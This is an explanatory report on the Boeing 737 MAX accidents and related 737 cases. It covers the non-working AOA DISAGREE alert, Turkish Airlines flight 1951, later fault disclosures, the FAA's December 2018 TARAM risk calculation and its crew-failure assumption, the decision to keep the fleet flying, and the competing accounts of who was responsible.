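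A software correction disabled the alert on aircraft without the optional indicator. In November 2014 Boeing had told its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, that the alert should not depend on the indicator, and Collins delivered software that met this requirement. In May 2015 Boeing reported that the alert could appear even when one vane supplied no valid data and the comparison was therefore meaningless. Collins fixed this by having the software check that the indicator was on the display before showing the alert. Boeing tested the correction in July 2015 and accepted it without noticing that the alert now depended on the indicator.

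| Date | Who learned that the alert did not work |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing engineers, during tests, and then Collins |
| By September 2017 | A Boeing employee representing the FAA, who agreed to delay the correction |
| After 29 October 2018 | The FAA itself |
| 6 November 2018 | Airlines and pilots, from a remark in a bulletin that the alert needed the optional indicator |
| Late April 2019 | The public, from news reports |

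Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to correct the software, when it expected to introduce the MAX 10. On 5 October 2017 an employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less urgent notice to airlines, because the missing alert was not considered a safety issue and had no crew procedure. Boeing prepared the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a manual that still described a working alert. By the time of the crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft in service lacked the alert.

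Boeing and the FAA each concluded after the Lion Air crash that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. Their argument was reasonable for the first seconds, because the alert did not instruct pilots to do anything and the crews already had airspeed and altitude alerts that led to specific checklists.

The argument is weaker for the time between flights. If the alert had worked, the captain of the 28 October flight could have reported that the vanes disagreed. That would have pointed engineers to the sensor they had replaced that day, instead of the parts they cleaned overnight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts this as one of at least three missed chances to find the faulty sensor before flight 610.

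The incorrect manual could also mislead pilots, because a crew who had read about the alert and did not see it could reasonably conclude that the vanes agreed. KNKT found that pilots would not have known the alert was unavailable, which reduced their understanding of the situation.

Boeing could be required to provide the alert even if it was not necessary for safety. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, wrote in July 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, every MAX had to have a working one. When a member of Congress asked about the alert, Muilenburg said Boeing had made a mistake. Hamilton said he was not sure why the company had not told its customers.

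### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

Pilots may know that a system exists without knowing which sensor it uses. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field short of the runway at Amsterdam. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including the three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board published its final report in 2010.

The 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which use radio waves to measure height above the ground. The right autopilot used the right altimeter. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left one unless the system had marked its data as invalid. The first officer, who was still in training on the route, was flying from the right seat with the right autopilot engaged. The accident then developed as follows:

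1. During the descent, the left altimeter wrongly showed a height of −8 feet, and the system accepted this as valid. The reading set off landing gear warnings, which the captain attributed to the radio altimeter.
2. At about 2,000 feet, the autothrottle responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down. It switched to a landing mode and reduced thrust to idle.
3. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft to join the final approach close to the runway, so it had to descend to the glide path from above. The crew needed low thrust for this maneuver, which made the idle setting look normal.
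4. The right autopilot had the correct height and kept following the glide path. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on it.
5. The speed fell well below the 144 knots the crew had selected. At about 460 feet the stick shaker started.
6. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle.
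7. The pilots applied full thrust nine seconds after the stick shaker had started. By then the aircraft had stalled, too low to recover.

The first officer responded to the stick shaker quickly enough to meet any certification assumption, but the autothrottle then reversed the response. As with MCAS, an effective response had to include switching off the automation.

The displays had shown signs of the problem for more than a minute, including the autothrottle mode name, RETARD, and a flashing box around the airspeed. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew missed the falling speed and should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because it was not stable. They were still completing the landing checklist at that height.

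Boeing's pilot manuals did not make clear that the autothrottle depended on the left radio altimeter even with the right autopilot engaged. In the guide airlines use when an aircraft has defective equipment before departure, Boeing told crews not to use the "associated" autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was not working. But the guide did not cover failures in flight, and crews could not tell from the word "associated" that the only autothrottle normally used the left altimeter.

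Boeing had received reports of similar events before the accident and had concluded that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. The board thought Boeing should have recognized the danger, but it also found that airlines had reported few of the events, which made the pattern harder to see.

Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher then at Lund University, studied the crew's actions for the Dutch Safety Board, which did not publish his study until 2020. Dekker argued that the pilots' training and manuals gave them every reason to think that the right autopilot protected them from a fault on the left. The automation also appeared to be doing what they wanted, since they needed to slow down and descend. He criticized Boeing for drawing attention to the pilots' vigilance and away from the design.

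The board and Dekker emphasized different parts of the same sequence. Pilots are supposed to monitor their airspeed on an approach, and they don't need to know how the autothrottle works to do so. But the captain had identified the faulty altimeter several minutes before the crash, and better information would have been most useful then. If he had known what else used the altimeter, he could have switched off the autothrottle long before the stick shaker started.

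A week after the accident, Boeing told 737 operators about the link between the altimeter and the autothrottle. 737-800 pilots had known about the autothrottle but not that it depended on one altimeter. Boeing later withheld the existence of MCAS as well as its dependence on one vane.

### Smoke from the LEAP-1B engine

Boeing said in a statement on the House report that it had "learned many hard lessons" from the accidents and its mistakes. Business Jet Traveler's *House Report Blasts Boeing, FAA for 737 Max Failures* lists the changes Boeing cited, including a permanent safety committee on its board and a new safety organization. Two later cases give some evidence of whether pilots now receive information sooner.

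The first concerns the LEAP-1B, the CFM International engine used on the 737 MAX. If a bird strike or a broken blade unbalances the fan at the front of the engine, a load reduction device lets part of the fan's support give way, which reduces the forces that the shaking engine passes to the wing. But this can also damage the oil system and let hot oil into the air that the engine supplies to the aircraft. Smoke from the left engine goes mainly to the cockpit, and smoke from the right engine to the cabin.

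This happened on two Southwest flights after bird strikes in 2023. In March, smoke entered the cabin after takeoff from Havana. In December, smoke entered the cockpit after takeoff from New Orleans, and the captain had difficulty seeing the instruments. Both aircraft landed safely.

The FAA said Boeing's customers were told about the problem after the bird strikes, and Southwest said it had informed its pilots. But in June 2025, 18 months after the New Orleans flight and more than two years after the Havana one, the NTSB was still concerned that some crews might not know about the risk. It asked the FAA to make sure airlines informed them, and to require a change to the engine once one was ready.

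The device worked as its manufacturer intended in both cases, but pilots needed to know that it could cause smoke as a side effect. Even well-informed pilots would have to put on oxygen masks, work out which engine was producing the smoke and shut off the air coming from it, possibly without a clear view of the controls. CFM and Boeing were developing software to close the air valve automatically, which would remove most of this work. Until the software was ready, telling pilots about the smoke was the quickest protection available.

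### The flight-guidance fault of 2026

The second case is a fault in the software that calculates the aircraft's vertical path. According to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*, the fault can disengage automated guidance during a go-around, when a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. It occurs in rare circumstances, after a precision approach with the autopilot engaged, if the pilots change the programmed flight path.

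| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The fault first appears in service, at the Canadian airline WestJet |
| August 2026 | Boeing informs all 737 operators |
| 26 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal makes the fault public, citing Boeing documents |
| 2 October 2026 | An FAA review board finds no safety risk |

The date for WestJet comes from Ostrower's *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (2026). Boeing said it had informed operators "last month", had reminded them of existing procedures and was working on a permanent correction, according to NBC News' *Boeing identifies 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature* (2026).

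About 21 months passed between the first event and the notice to all operators, compared with 15 months between Boeing's discovery of the AOA DISAGREE fault and the November 2018 bulletin. The comparison is not exact, because a manufacturer may need time to understand a rare event reported by one airline, whereas Boeing understood that fault immediately and decided to wait.

In other respects Boeing did better in 2026. It told airlines about the fault before the public knew, and without an accident to prompt it. *Boeing works to correct 737 flight guidance software flaw* (Corry, 2026) reports that Boeing also notified the FAA. Southwest and United then asked Boeing to pause deliveries of 737s with the affected software. They could do this only because they knew which software version had the fault.

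Ostrower reports that US airlines had already avoided the new version for years because of other glitches and kept using software introduced almost a decade earlier. They do not have that choice with the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which rely on the latest version.

The FAA explained its finding by saying that "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications are "clear and unambiguous". This is again an assumption about how pilots will respond, here during a go-around, when they are busy and close to the ground. But it is easier to defend than the assumption for MCAS, because pilots have to fly without help when guidance disengages, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer against them.

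Pilots also need to know how to restore the guidance, but they had a description of the fault before they had a standard procedure for doing so. Boeing was still working with airlines to formalize one when the FAA announced its finding, according to The Jakarta Post's *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'* (2026).

### A checklist for judging a disclosure

An airline, a pilots' union or a regulator can ask these questions about any automatic function or known fault:

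1. **Function:** Does the manual name the function and explain what it can move or switch off, and under what conditions?
2. **Inputs:** Can pilots find out which sensors it uses and what else goes wrong when one of them fails?
3. **Cues:** Does the manufacturer describe everything the crew will see, hear and feel, including misleading alerts?
4. **Action:** Do pilots know what stops the failure from returning, and which natural responses make it worse?
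5. **Time:** If they have only seconds to act, can they rely on an alert or a practiced response, or would they have to remember a page in a manual?
6. **Accuracy:** Does the description match the software and optional equipment on the aircraft they actually fly?
7. **Recipients:** Has the information reached line pilots and mechanics, or only the airline's managers?
8. **Delay:** When did the manufacturer learn of the problem, when did it tell airlines and the regulator, and what explains any gap?
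9. **Incentives:** Would fuller disclosure have cost the manufacturer money, for example by requiring more training, and did anyone without that interest review the decision?

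## Acting when an event in service contradicts the assumption

The Lion Air crash gave Boeing and the FAA evidence that an airline crew might not stop repeated nose-down trim in time. They responded by reminding pilots of the runaway stabilizer procedure while Boeing worked on new software. The MAX kept flying until three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

### The bulletin and the emergency directive

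Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. As quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it warned that a false AOA reading could make the trim system move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time, and that the movement could restart five seconds after each trim input until pilots used the cut-out switches. The bulletin accurately described a malfunctioning MCAS but did not name the system.

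The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) made similar instructions mandatory and gave airlines three days to add them to the flight manual. It listed nine possible signs of a false AOA reading, including a stick shaker on one side, disagreement alerts and a heavier control column. If the stabilizer moved nose-down without a command and any of these signs was present, pilots had to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave electric trim cut off for the rest of the flight.

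The new manual text ended by advising pilots that they might need to pull harder at first and that electric trim "can be used" to neutralize the control force before they switched the electric trim off. They could also trim by hand. The text contained no warning that the manual wheel might be hard to turn and no advice about speed or engine thrust. It also omitted two facts that would have helped a crew, namely that the stabilizer movement could restart five seconds after a trim input and that MCAS worked only with the flaps up.

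The directive did not name MCAS either, although a draft had. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson explained the deletion in written answers printed in *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record of a December 2019 hearing. He wrote that the investigation was at an early stage and that a name pilots could not find in their manuals might confuse them in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer instead of trying to troubleshoot MCAS.

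Mica Endsley, the former Air Force chief scientist, disagreed. She told the committee that the directive listed many symptoms that did not point clearly to MCAS, and referred pilots to a procedure for a failure with different cues. The directive also required no training. Dickson's argument is reasonable for the first seconds of an emergency, when a pilot needs an action more than an explanation. It is weaker for a directive, because pilots read it on the ground and have time to learn both.

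Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for information. The message described what activated the system and how fast and how far it moved the stabilizer, and stated that it could activate repeatedly. This gave airlines a fuller description within two weeks of the crash, but the mandatory manual text stayed the same.

The FAA estimated that carrying out the directive would take one hour of work per aircraft and cost $3,825 in total for the 45 MAX aircraft registered in the United States. It called the directive an interim action, and Dickson later wrote that the agency had already decided to require a design change.

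### The December 2018 risk calculation

The FAA then estimated how many more crashes the fault might cause. It used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), its standard method for calculating the risk from a safety problem in airliners already in service. The FAA uses the results to decide whether a condition is unsafe and which corrective action to take, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

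For a fault like this one, the core of the calculation is a multiplication:

expected crashes = flight hours × false activations per hour × share of crews that fail to recover

The analysis of 3 December 2018 assumed that the future fleet would have 4,800 aircraft, that the period would be 30 years and that 1 crew in 100 would fail. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the last assumption meant that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond successfully within 10 seconds. According to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, the result without a design change was 15.4 crashes, or about one every two years, and 2,921 deaths.

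Working backward from this result gives the other factors. The steps below assume that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, as in the earlier examples, and that the whole fleet is in service from the start.

1. The fleet flies 4,800 × 3,000 × 30 = 432 million hours.
2. If 1 crew in 100 fails and there are 15.4 crashes, MCAS must activate falsely about 1,540 times.
3. That is one false activation in about 280,000 flight hours.
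4. The deaths come to about 190 per crash. The FAA added five people on the ground for every 100 on board, which implies about 181 on board.

KNKT's count of stick shaker events on 737s suggests one AOA failure in roughly 10 million flight hours. The implied rate of false activations is about 35 times higher. At KNKT's rate, the same method would have predicted about 0.4 crashes instead of 15.4. The FAA may have given weight to the MAX having suffered an AOA failure within 18 months of entering service, or the calculation may have included other factors.

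Even that lower figure would have warranted action. The Columbian reports that the FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive if the predicted number exceeds 0.02. The actual result was 770 times this threshold, or about one crash per 28 million flight hours. That rate is 36 times the customary limit for a catastrophic failure.

### How much depends on the crew figure

The FAA expected a fix for MCAS by July 2019, so the risk until then was more relevant to its decision than the risk of flying the MAX with the original MCAS for 30 years. At the implied rate in the table, MCAS would activate falsely about 2.4 times in seven months across 387 aircraft, the size of the fleet in March 2019.

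| Crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one crash in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 21% |
| 1 in 3 | 513 | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 70% |

A crash before the fix looks unlikely under the FAA's assumption, but more likely than not if half of all crews fail. The choice between leaving the fleet in service and grounding it therefore depended heavily on the crew failure rate, for which the FAA had almost no data.

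Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he had once chosen such a number for a different TARAM analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a certain failure, and their estimates varied enormously. He settled on 1 in 100, based on his own experience. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

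Service experience already counted against the assumption. By December 2018 two crews had faced a false MCAS activation, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be about 2 percent. The crew that survived had taken minutes to use the cut-out switches. Neither crew had seen the FAA's directive, which was meant to reduce such failures, but the FAA had no test showing that reading it would lower the failure rate to 1 percent.

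Research on startled pilots also suggested that 10 seconds was optimistic. In a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Michael Gillen concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. Pilots may not need their full abilities for a practiced response, but they probably do to work out which of several alerts matters.

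### The case for keeping the fleet flying

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision in an interview with the committee's staff in December 2019. They asked whether several discoveries after the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on a single sensor, had worried him. He said they had not, because the cockpit's design philosophy was based on pilots intervening. "Pilots are part of the system," he said, "and we rely on the pilots to do certain things."

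Officials had several reasons to think this would be enough for a few months. Pilots already trained for a runaway stabilizer, and the crew of 28 October had landed safely without knowing about MCAS. The directive listed what every other crew should look for. The Lion Air aircraft was also unusual in having a wrongly calibrated sensor that mechanics had failed to detect. In February 2019 FAA officials described the accident to two committee chairmen as a "one-off".

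They also expected a permanent solution soon. Bahrami said work on new software began right after the accident. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work might take "maybe six weeks-ish".

Dickson, who joined the FAA after these decisions, added that TARAM was only one of the agency's tools. He wrote that the FAA would never accept a risk of more accidents without acting immediately, and that it had issued the directive before the analysis was complete. He told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident, but in his later written answers he said the agency had known after the accident that a faulty AOA sensor had caused MCAS to trim the aircraft nose-down.

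The case was coherent, but officials answered doubts about pilots' responses by pointing out that the design relied on pilots to respond, which was the assumption the accident had just called into question. The "one-off" argument was better, because a second false reading was unlikely on any particular flight. But the FAA's own analysis predicted many more false readings across the fleet, and birds, ice or electrical faults could cause them, as could bad calibration.

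It is unclear how much the analysis influenced senior officials. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered it three times between 28 November and 6 February. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA did not tell the committee which other officials had seen it before the second crash.

### Why cutting off the trim was not enough on flight 302

The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the directive's text in their manual and most likely cut off electric trim, the directive's main step, in well under a minute.

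But the switches only stop further movement. The stabilizer was at 4.6 units before MCAS moved it and at 2.3 when the crew used the switches. To return it to 4.6 at 0.2 degrees per second, the captain would have needed another 11.5 seconds of continuous nose-up trim. MCAS could not have moved the stabilizer while he held the trim switch. After releasing it, he would have had five seconds to cut off electric trim before MCAS could start again.

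The safest sequence was therefore to trim until the column felt light and then cut off electric trim at once. The directive put the trimming step in a note after the main instructions, as something pilots could do. A pilot who had just recognized a runaway stabilizer had good reason to cut off electric trim immediately, especially if holding the trim switch had not yet made the column light.

With electric trim off, the crew had only the manual trim wheels. These turn a long screw that raises or lowers the front of the stabilizer, so the pilots' arms have to do the motor's work. Two things made this harder on flight 302:

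- **Speed:** The force of the air on the tail rises with the square of airspeed. At 340 knots, which the aircraft exceeded within a minute of the cut-out, it is about 85 percent greater than at 250 knots for the same tail position.
- **Pulling on the column:** To hold the nose up, the pilots had to raise the elevators. Air striking the raised elevators pushes the stabilizer toward nose-down trim, against the direction in which the pilots needed to turn the wheel.

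The pilots were already pulling hard on the column, which left them little strength for the trim wheel. Easing the column forward would have taken some load off the jackscrew, but the nose would have dropped.

Reducing thrust would eventually have helped by slowing the aircraft, but it would also have let the nose drop, because the engines hang below the wings. The stick shaker was warning of a stall, which normally means an aircraft needs more speed. Pilots who believed this warning would have been reluctant to slow down, even with the overspeed warning sounding.

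The directive had no step for a crew that could not turn the trim wheel by hand. It told pilots to leave electric trim off, but the electric motor was the only other way to move the stabilizer back. Turning electric trim on again, as the crew apparently did, also allowed MCAS to reactivate. Investigators disagree about how much the crew's handling of thrust and trim contributed to the crash.

Better disclosure might have helped, for example by telling pilots to trim first, watch their speed and expect a heavy wheel. They would still have had to act correctly within seconds, with a stick shaker running and a false airspeed on one display. The FAA's assumption did not account for crews that chose the right procedure and found the right switches but still failed to regain control.

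### Inform, restrict, modify or ground

Each option open to Boeing and the FAA in late 2018 would have changed a different part of the risk calculation.

| Option | Effect on the risk | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Inform pilots | Fewer crews fail | Days for a bulletin, months for simulator training |
| Restrict operations or deliveries | Fewer flight hours or fewer faulty sensors | Days to weeks |
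| Modify the aircraft | Fewer false activations, and weaker ones | Six weeks by Boeing's first estimate, two years in fact |
| Ground the fleet | No flight hours | Immediately |

Boeing and the FAA chose to inform pilots at once and modify the aircraft later. This would have been a good plan if the information had been effective or the modification had been quick. They could have tested the information by giving crews the directive and then simulating a false angle-of-attack reading on a later flight. Even three crews might have shown that the trim wheel was a problem, because any crew that cut off electric trim at high speed with the stabilizer far out of position would have had to turn the wheel by hand.

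The FAA could also have imposed restrictions that would have cost far less than a grounding, such as requiring a test of the AOA sensors on every aircraft. When the FAA (2020) replaced the emergency directive two years later, it required such a test, along with new software, rerouted trim wiring and an operational readiness flight. A sensor test could have found a calibration error like the one on the Lion Air aircraft, but it would probably not have saved the Ethiopian flight, where the left AOA reading jumped shortly after takeoff.

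Another possible restriction was to pause deliveries. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two accidents, increasing the fleet from about 240 to 387. Without those deliveries, the fleet would have been flying almost 40 percent fewer hours by March 2019. A pause would have affected Boeing's income but would not have forced airlines to cancel flights on aircraft they already had.

The modification took much longer than predicted, partly because its scope grew. Matthew Kiefer, a member of the technical board that reviewed it, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in December 2019 that, besides changing MCAS, the new software made the flight control computers check each other's trim commands. This protected against trim faults unrelated to AOA sensors.

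A longer wait means more flight hours and therefore more risk. At the FAA's assumed crew failure rate, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of a crash in six weeks and a 2.4 percent chance in seven months. If the FAA had set an end date when it approved continued flying, Boeing's delays would have forced the agency to reconsider. A six-week limit starting at the meeting with the pilots' union would have expired in early January, two months before the second crash.

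Pilot retraining also moved slowly. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots learn about the redesigned MCAS only by reading about it. On 1 March the head of the FAA's training board for the MAX agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted it would be enough. The two sides planned simulator tests in Miami for 13 March, but the FAA grounded the aircraft that day.

Grounding was the only option that did not depend on a sensor, a crew or the timing of a software update. It was also the most expensive option for airlines and Boeing, and after the Ethiopian crash regulators disagreed about what evidence would justify it. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

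The FAA changed its position the next day. In a call that morning, Boeing showed Bahrami the paths of the two flights laid over each other, and they were clearly similar. Investigators had also found part of the flap mechanism at the crash site in the retracted position, which meant MCAS could have been active. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and said the fleet had to be grounded. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m.

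The FAA waited for evidence that the second accident resembled the first, while other regulators acted on the possibility. Waiting protects airlines from groundings based on coincidence, since two crashes of the same model can have unrelated causes. But the FAA already knew of an unsafe condition that Boeing had not yet corrected, and it had predicted further crashes from it. Given this, a second unexplained crash soon after takeoff was a reason to ground the model until the data arrived.

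### The National Academies review

The 2020 certification law required the FAA to have the National Academies assess TARAM and recommend improvements. The Academies made 13 recommendations, most of them about the data used in the calculation and the people who do it. According to FLYING, an aviation magazine, the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no formal or recurrent training in it. The only published national guidance was a handbook.

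The National Academies made two recommendations that address the weakness in the December 2018 analysis. They asked the FAA to give its engineers guidance on how uncertain inputs affect the result, and to start measuring how flight, maintenance and cabin crews perform in a wide range of situations. With that guidance, the decision-makers might have seen a range of results like those in the table above instead of the single figure of 15.4. The second recommendation would take much longer to carry out, because crews' performance in one failure may be a poor guide to their performance in another.

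The reviewers also recommended independent checks of the analysis, at least after significant safety incidents in flight. They suggested learning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which estimates the probability of whole chains of failures. The National Academies said the safety assessments that manufacturers prepare for certification could provide further data. Using them would save work, but it is risky when an accident has just cast doubt on one of them. For example, Boeing's assessment of MCAS would have given the FAA the same assumption about pilots that the Lion Air crash contradicted.

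FAA management declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so they could not examine how the agency had chosen its inputs. They explained why the method could produce a misleading number, but not who chose 1 in 100 or on what basis.

Evidence of change since then is limited. The FAA said it was carefully reviewing the report, and Jones told The Columbian he had heard from former colleagues that the agency was setting up a group to improve its TARAM analyses. On certification, Dickson had written after the 2019 hearing that the FAA was re-examining its assumptions about crew responses in current projects and reviewing its guidance to account for differences in pilot training and proficiency around the world.

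## Deciding who is responsible

Most serious accidents have several causes, and a person can help cause an accident without doing anything wrong. An act or condition is causally responsible for an accident if the accident would have been less likely without it. Professional responsibility depends on whether people did what their role required, given the information and time they had. Legal responsibility depends on whether someone broke a particular rule or owes compensation.

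A bird probably set off the Ethiopian Airlines accident, but only people and organizations can have professional or legal duties. Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair shop that had worked on the Lion Air sensor, had such duties, and the FAA revoked its certificate in October 2019 because it had broken repair rules. The shop could no longer keep working, but the revocation did not determine whether it was liable for the Lion Air crash.

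Accident investigators mainly look for causes. Under international standards, the purpose of their investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. People still use their reports to assign blame, which is one reason investigators argue over which causes to list.

### The nine factors in the Indonesian report

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air flight 610 in chronological order, without ranking them. According to PBS (2019), Indonesian investigators told reporters that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent.

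| Subject | Contributing factors |
|---|---|
| Design and certification | Wrong assumptions about how crews would respond; approval of a single sensor because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the alerts; the dependence on one sensor itself |
| Information for crews and mechanics | No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training; an AOA DISAGREE alert that did not work |
| Maintenance and records | A wrongly calibrated sensor; no proof that mechanics had tested it properly after installation; an incomplete log entry after the previous flight |
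| The accident crew | Difficulty managing the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls |

Five of the nine factors concern Boeing's design, its certification or the information Boeing supplied. The count does not measure Boeing's share of responsibility, because KNKT could have divided the same events into more or fewer factors. The list is more useful for identifying who could have stopped the sequence of events.

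### The case against the crews and airlines

The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, makes the most detailed case that the Ethiopian crew contributed to their accident. It focuses on the time between takeoff and the first MCAS activation. The memorized steps for recovering from a stall are to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and gently lower the nose. It argues that the pilots should have followed all of these steps when the stick shaker started, but they only lowered the nose.

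The airspeed disagreement alert appeared five seconds after the stick shaker started. In the checklist for that alert, pilots switch off the autopilot and autothrottle, raise the nose to 10 degrees and set the engines to 80 percent. The captain instead left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. If he had followed the checklist, the aircraft would probably have been slower when MCAS activated, and the column and the manual trim wheel would have been easier to move.

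The BEA also criticizes the airline. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. Ethiopian Airlines had sent its pilots the new information about MCAS only through an electronic document system called Logipad, so it could not be sure that they had read and understood it.

KNKT found that the Lion Air flight 610 pilots' problems with manual flying, checklists and communication had already appeared during their training. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) adds that the aircraft took off in an unairworthy condition because earlier faults were poorly documented.

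This case deserves attention because the same weaknesses would be dangerous on any aircraft, and an airline can correct them without waiting for a new design. But the BEA's own account links some of the Ethiopian crew's problems to the broken vane. The vane's false data kept the autothrottle from changing modes, so the engines stayed at takeoff thrust. It also produced a false minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum operating speed of 340 knots. When the autopilot engaged, it lowered the nose to accelerate toward that false minimum.

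The captain could still have pulled the thrust levers back. But while one faulty sensor was setting off alerts for two different memorized procedures, the crew also had to notice that the automation had failed to reduce thrust.

### The case against Boeing

Boeing decided what pilots would have to do if MCAS failed. A more skilled crew might have recovered either aircraft, but with the software Boeing introduced after the accidents, no crew would have had to stop MCAS.

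KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about crews, combined with repeated MCAS activation, were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the "major" rating, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Amdye Ayalew, the head of Ethiopia's investigation, blamed Boeing for failing to reveal the problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews (2022).

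Boeing used accepted industry assumptions, which is a serious defense against a charge of breaking the rules but does not change what caused the crashes. It is a weaker defense of Boeing's professional conduct, because Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might respond too slowly.

### The case against the FAA

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing and the FAA, whose oversight it called "grossly insufficient". The FAA had published the guidance that the four-second assumption was based on, and had delegated final approval of the MCAS safety assessments to Boeing. The FAA then left the aircraft in service after estimating that the original design would cause more crashes.

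The FAA has a better defense for the first accident, Lion Air flight 610, than for the second, because its engineers had incomplete and partly outdated information about MCAS before the first crash.

The committee's report is strong evidence about decisions inside the two organizations, because it draws on internal documents and interviews. It covers the pilots' actions in less depth, so it cannot show how responsible the crews were.

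### Responsibility spread among many people

Each person involved may have known too little to see the danger. The leaders of the MAX program said they had not known about the ten-second simulator result, the FAA's training staff did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and the mechanics in Jakarta did not know that the stick shaker had run throughout the previous flight.

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find one who knew enough, and had enough control, to be responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. The MAX program is a good example.

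The argument explains why it is difficult to blame an individual, but it is a weaker excuse for Boeing as a company. Boeing divided up the work, chose who received which documents and certified that the finished design complied with the rules. If nobody at Boeing knew how MCAS, its sensor and the expected pilot response fitted together, Boeing was responsible for that gap. The same applies to the FAA, which separated its engineers from its training staff.

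### What the investigators of flight 302 disagree about

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed the accident on MCAS and listed only contributing factors related to the system. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the report to include the crew's actions too. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) calls this a "rare fracture" among agencies working on the same investigation.

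| Question | Ethiopian bureau | NTSB and BEA | What the recorded data can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was the left AOA reading wrong? | Electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production | An object, most likely a bird, broke the vane | The reading jumped suddenly and the heater failed, which fits an impact; the recorder cannot identify the object |
| Could the crew have recovered? | No, MCAS made the dive unrecoverable | Yes, with more electric trim and less thrust | Electric trim could still raise the nose after MCAS activated, so recovery was physically possible at first |
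| Did the crew contribute? | The bureau lists no crew factor | Yes, through insufficient trim and excessive speed | What the pilots did and when, but not why |

The BEA's evidence for a bird strike includes wind tunnel tests and an analysis of how the vane broke. The victims' families were suing the sensor's manufacturer, which did the analysis and so had an interest in the result. But the sudden jump in the reading and the loss of the heater also fit an impact. The cause of the sensor failure matters for blame because a production fault would be another failure by Boeing, whereas any airliner can hit a bird. It matters less for the design of MCAS, which should have been safe after either event.

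The disagreement over recovery comes partly from two meanings of "recoverable". When the crew cut off electric trim, the captain had used only about half the nose-up trim he needed to reverse the MCAS commands. His trim switches worked, so a pilot who understood the failure could have kept trimming until the column felt light. This supports the view of the NTSB and the BEA that recovery was physically possible.

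The recorder cannot show whether an ordinary crew would have trimmed enough. According to the BEA, pilots in a Boeing engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed. But they presumably knew they were there to study MCAS, so their response is weak evidence of how a crew surprised by it would react. The BEA also places the cut-out during the captain's nine-second trim input. If that is correct, the crew may have followed the emergency directive just when further trimming would have helped them more.

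The NTSB wanted the report to name two causes, the MCAS commands and the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, and to list the airline's failure to prepare its pilots as a contributing factor. In 2019, the agency had criticized Boeing and the FAA for assuming that pilots would respond correctly amid several alerts. These positions are compatible because a mistake that a designer should have expected is still a cause of an accident.

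Some questions remain open even with good data. The BEA thinks the pilots most probably never saw the airspeed and altitude disagreement messages, because neither pilot mentioned them. But pilots under stress may see a message and say nothing. The BEA also objected that the published voice transcript left out passages showing the first officer's difficulties. Without those passages, it is harder for outsiders to judge for themselves.

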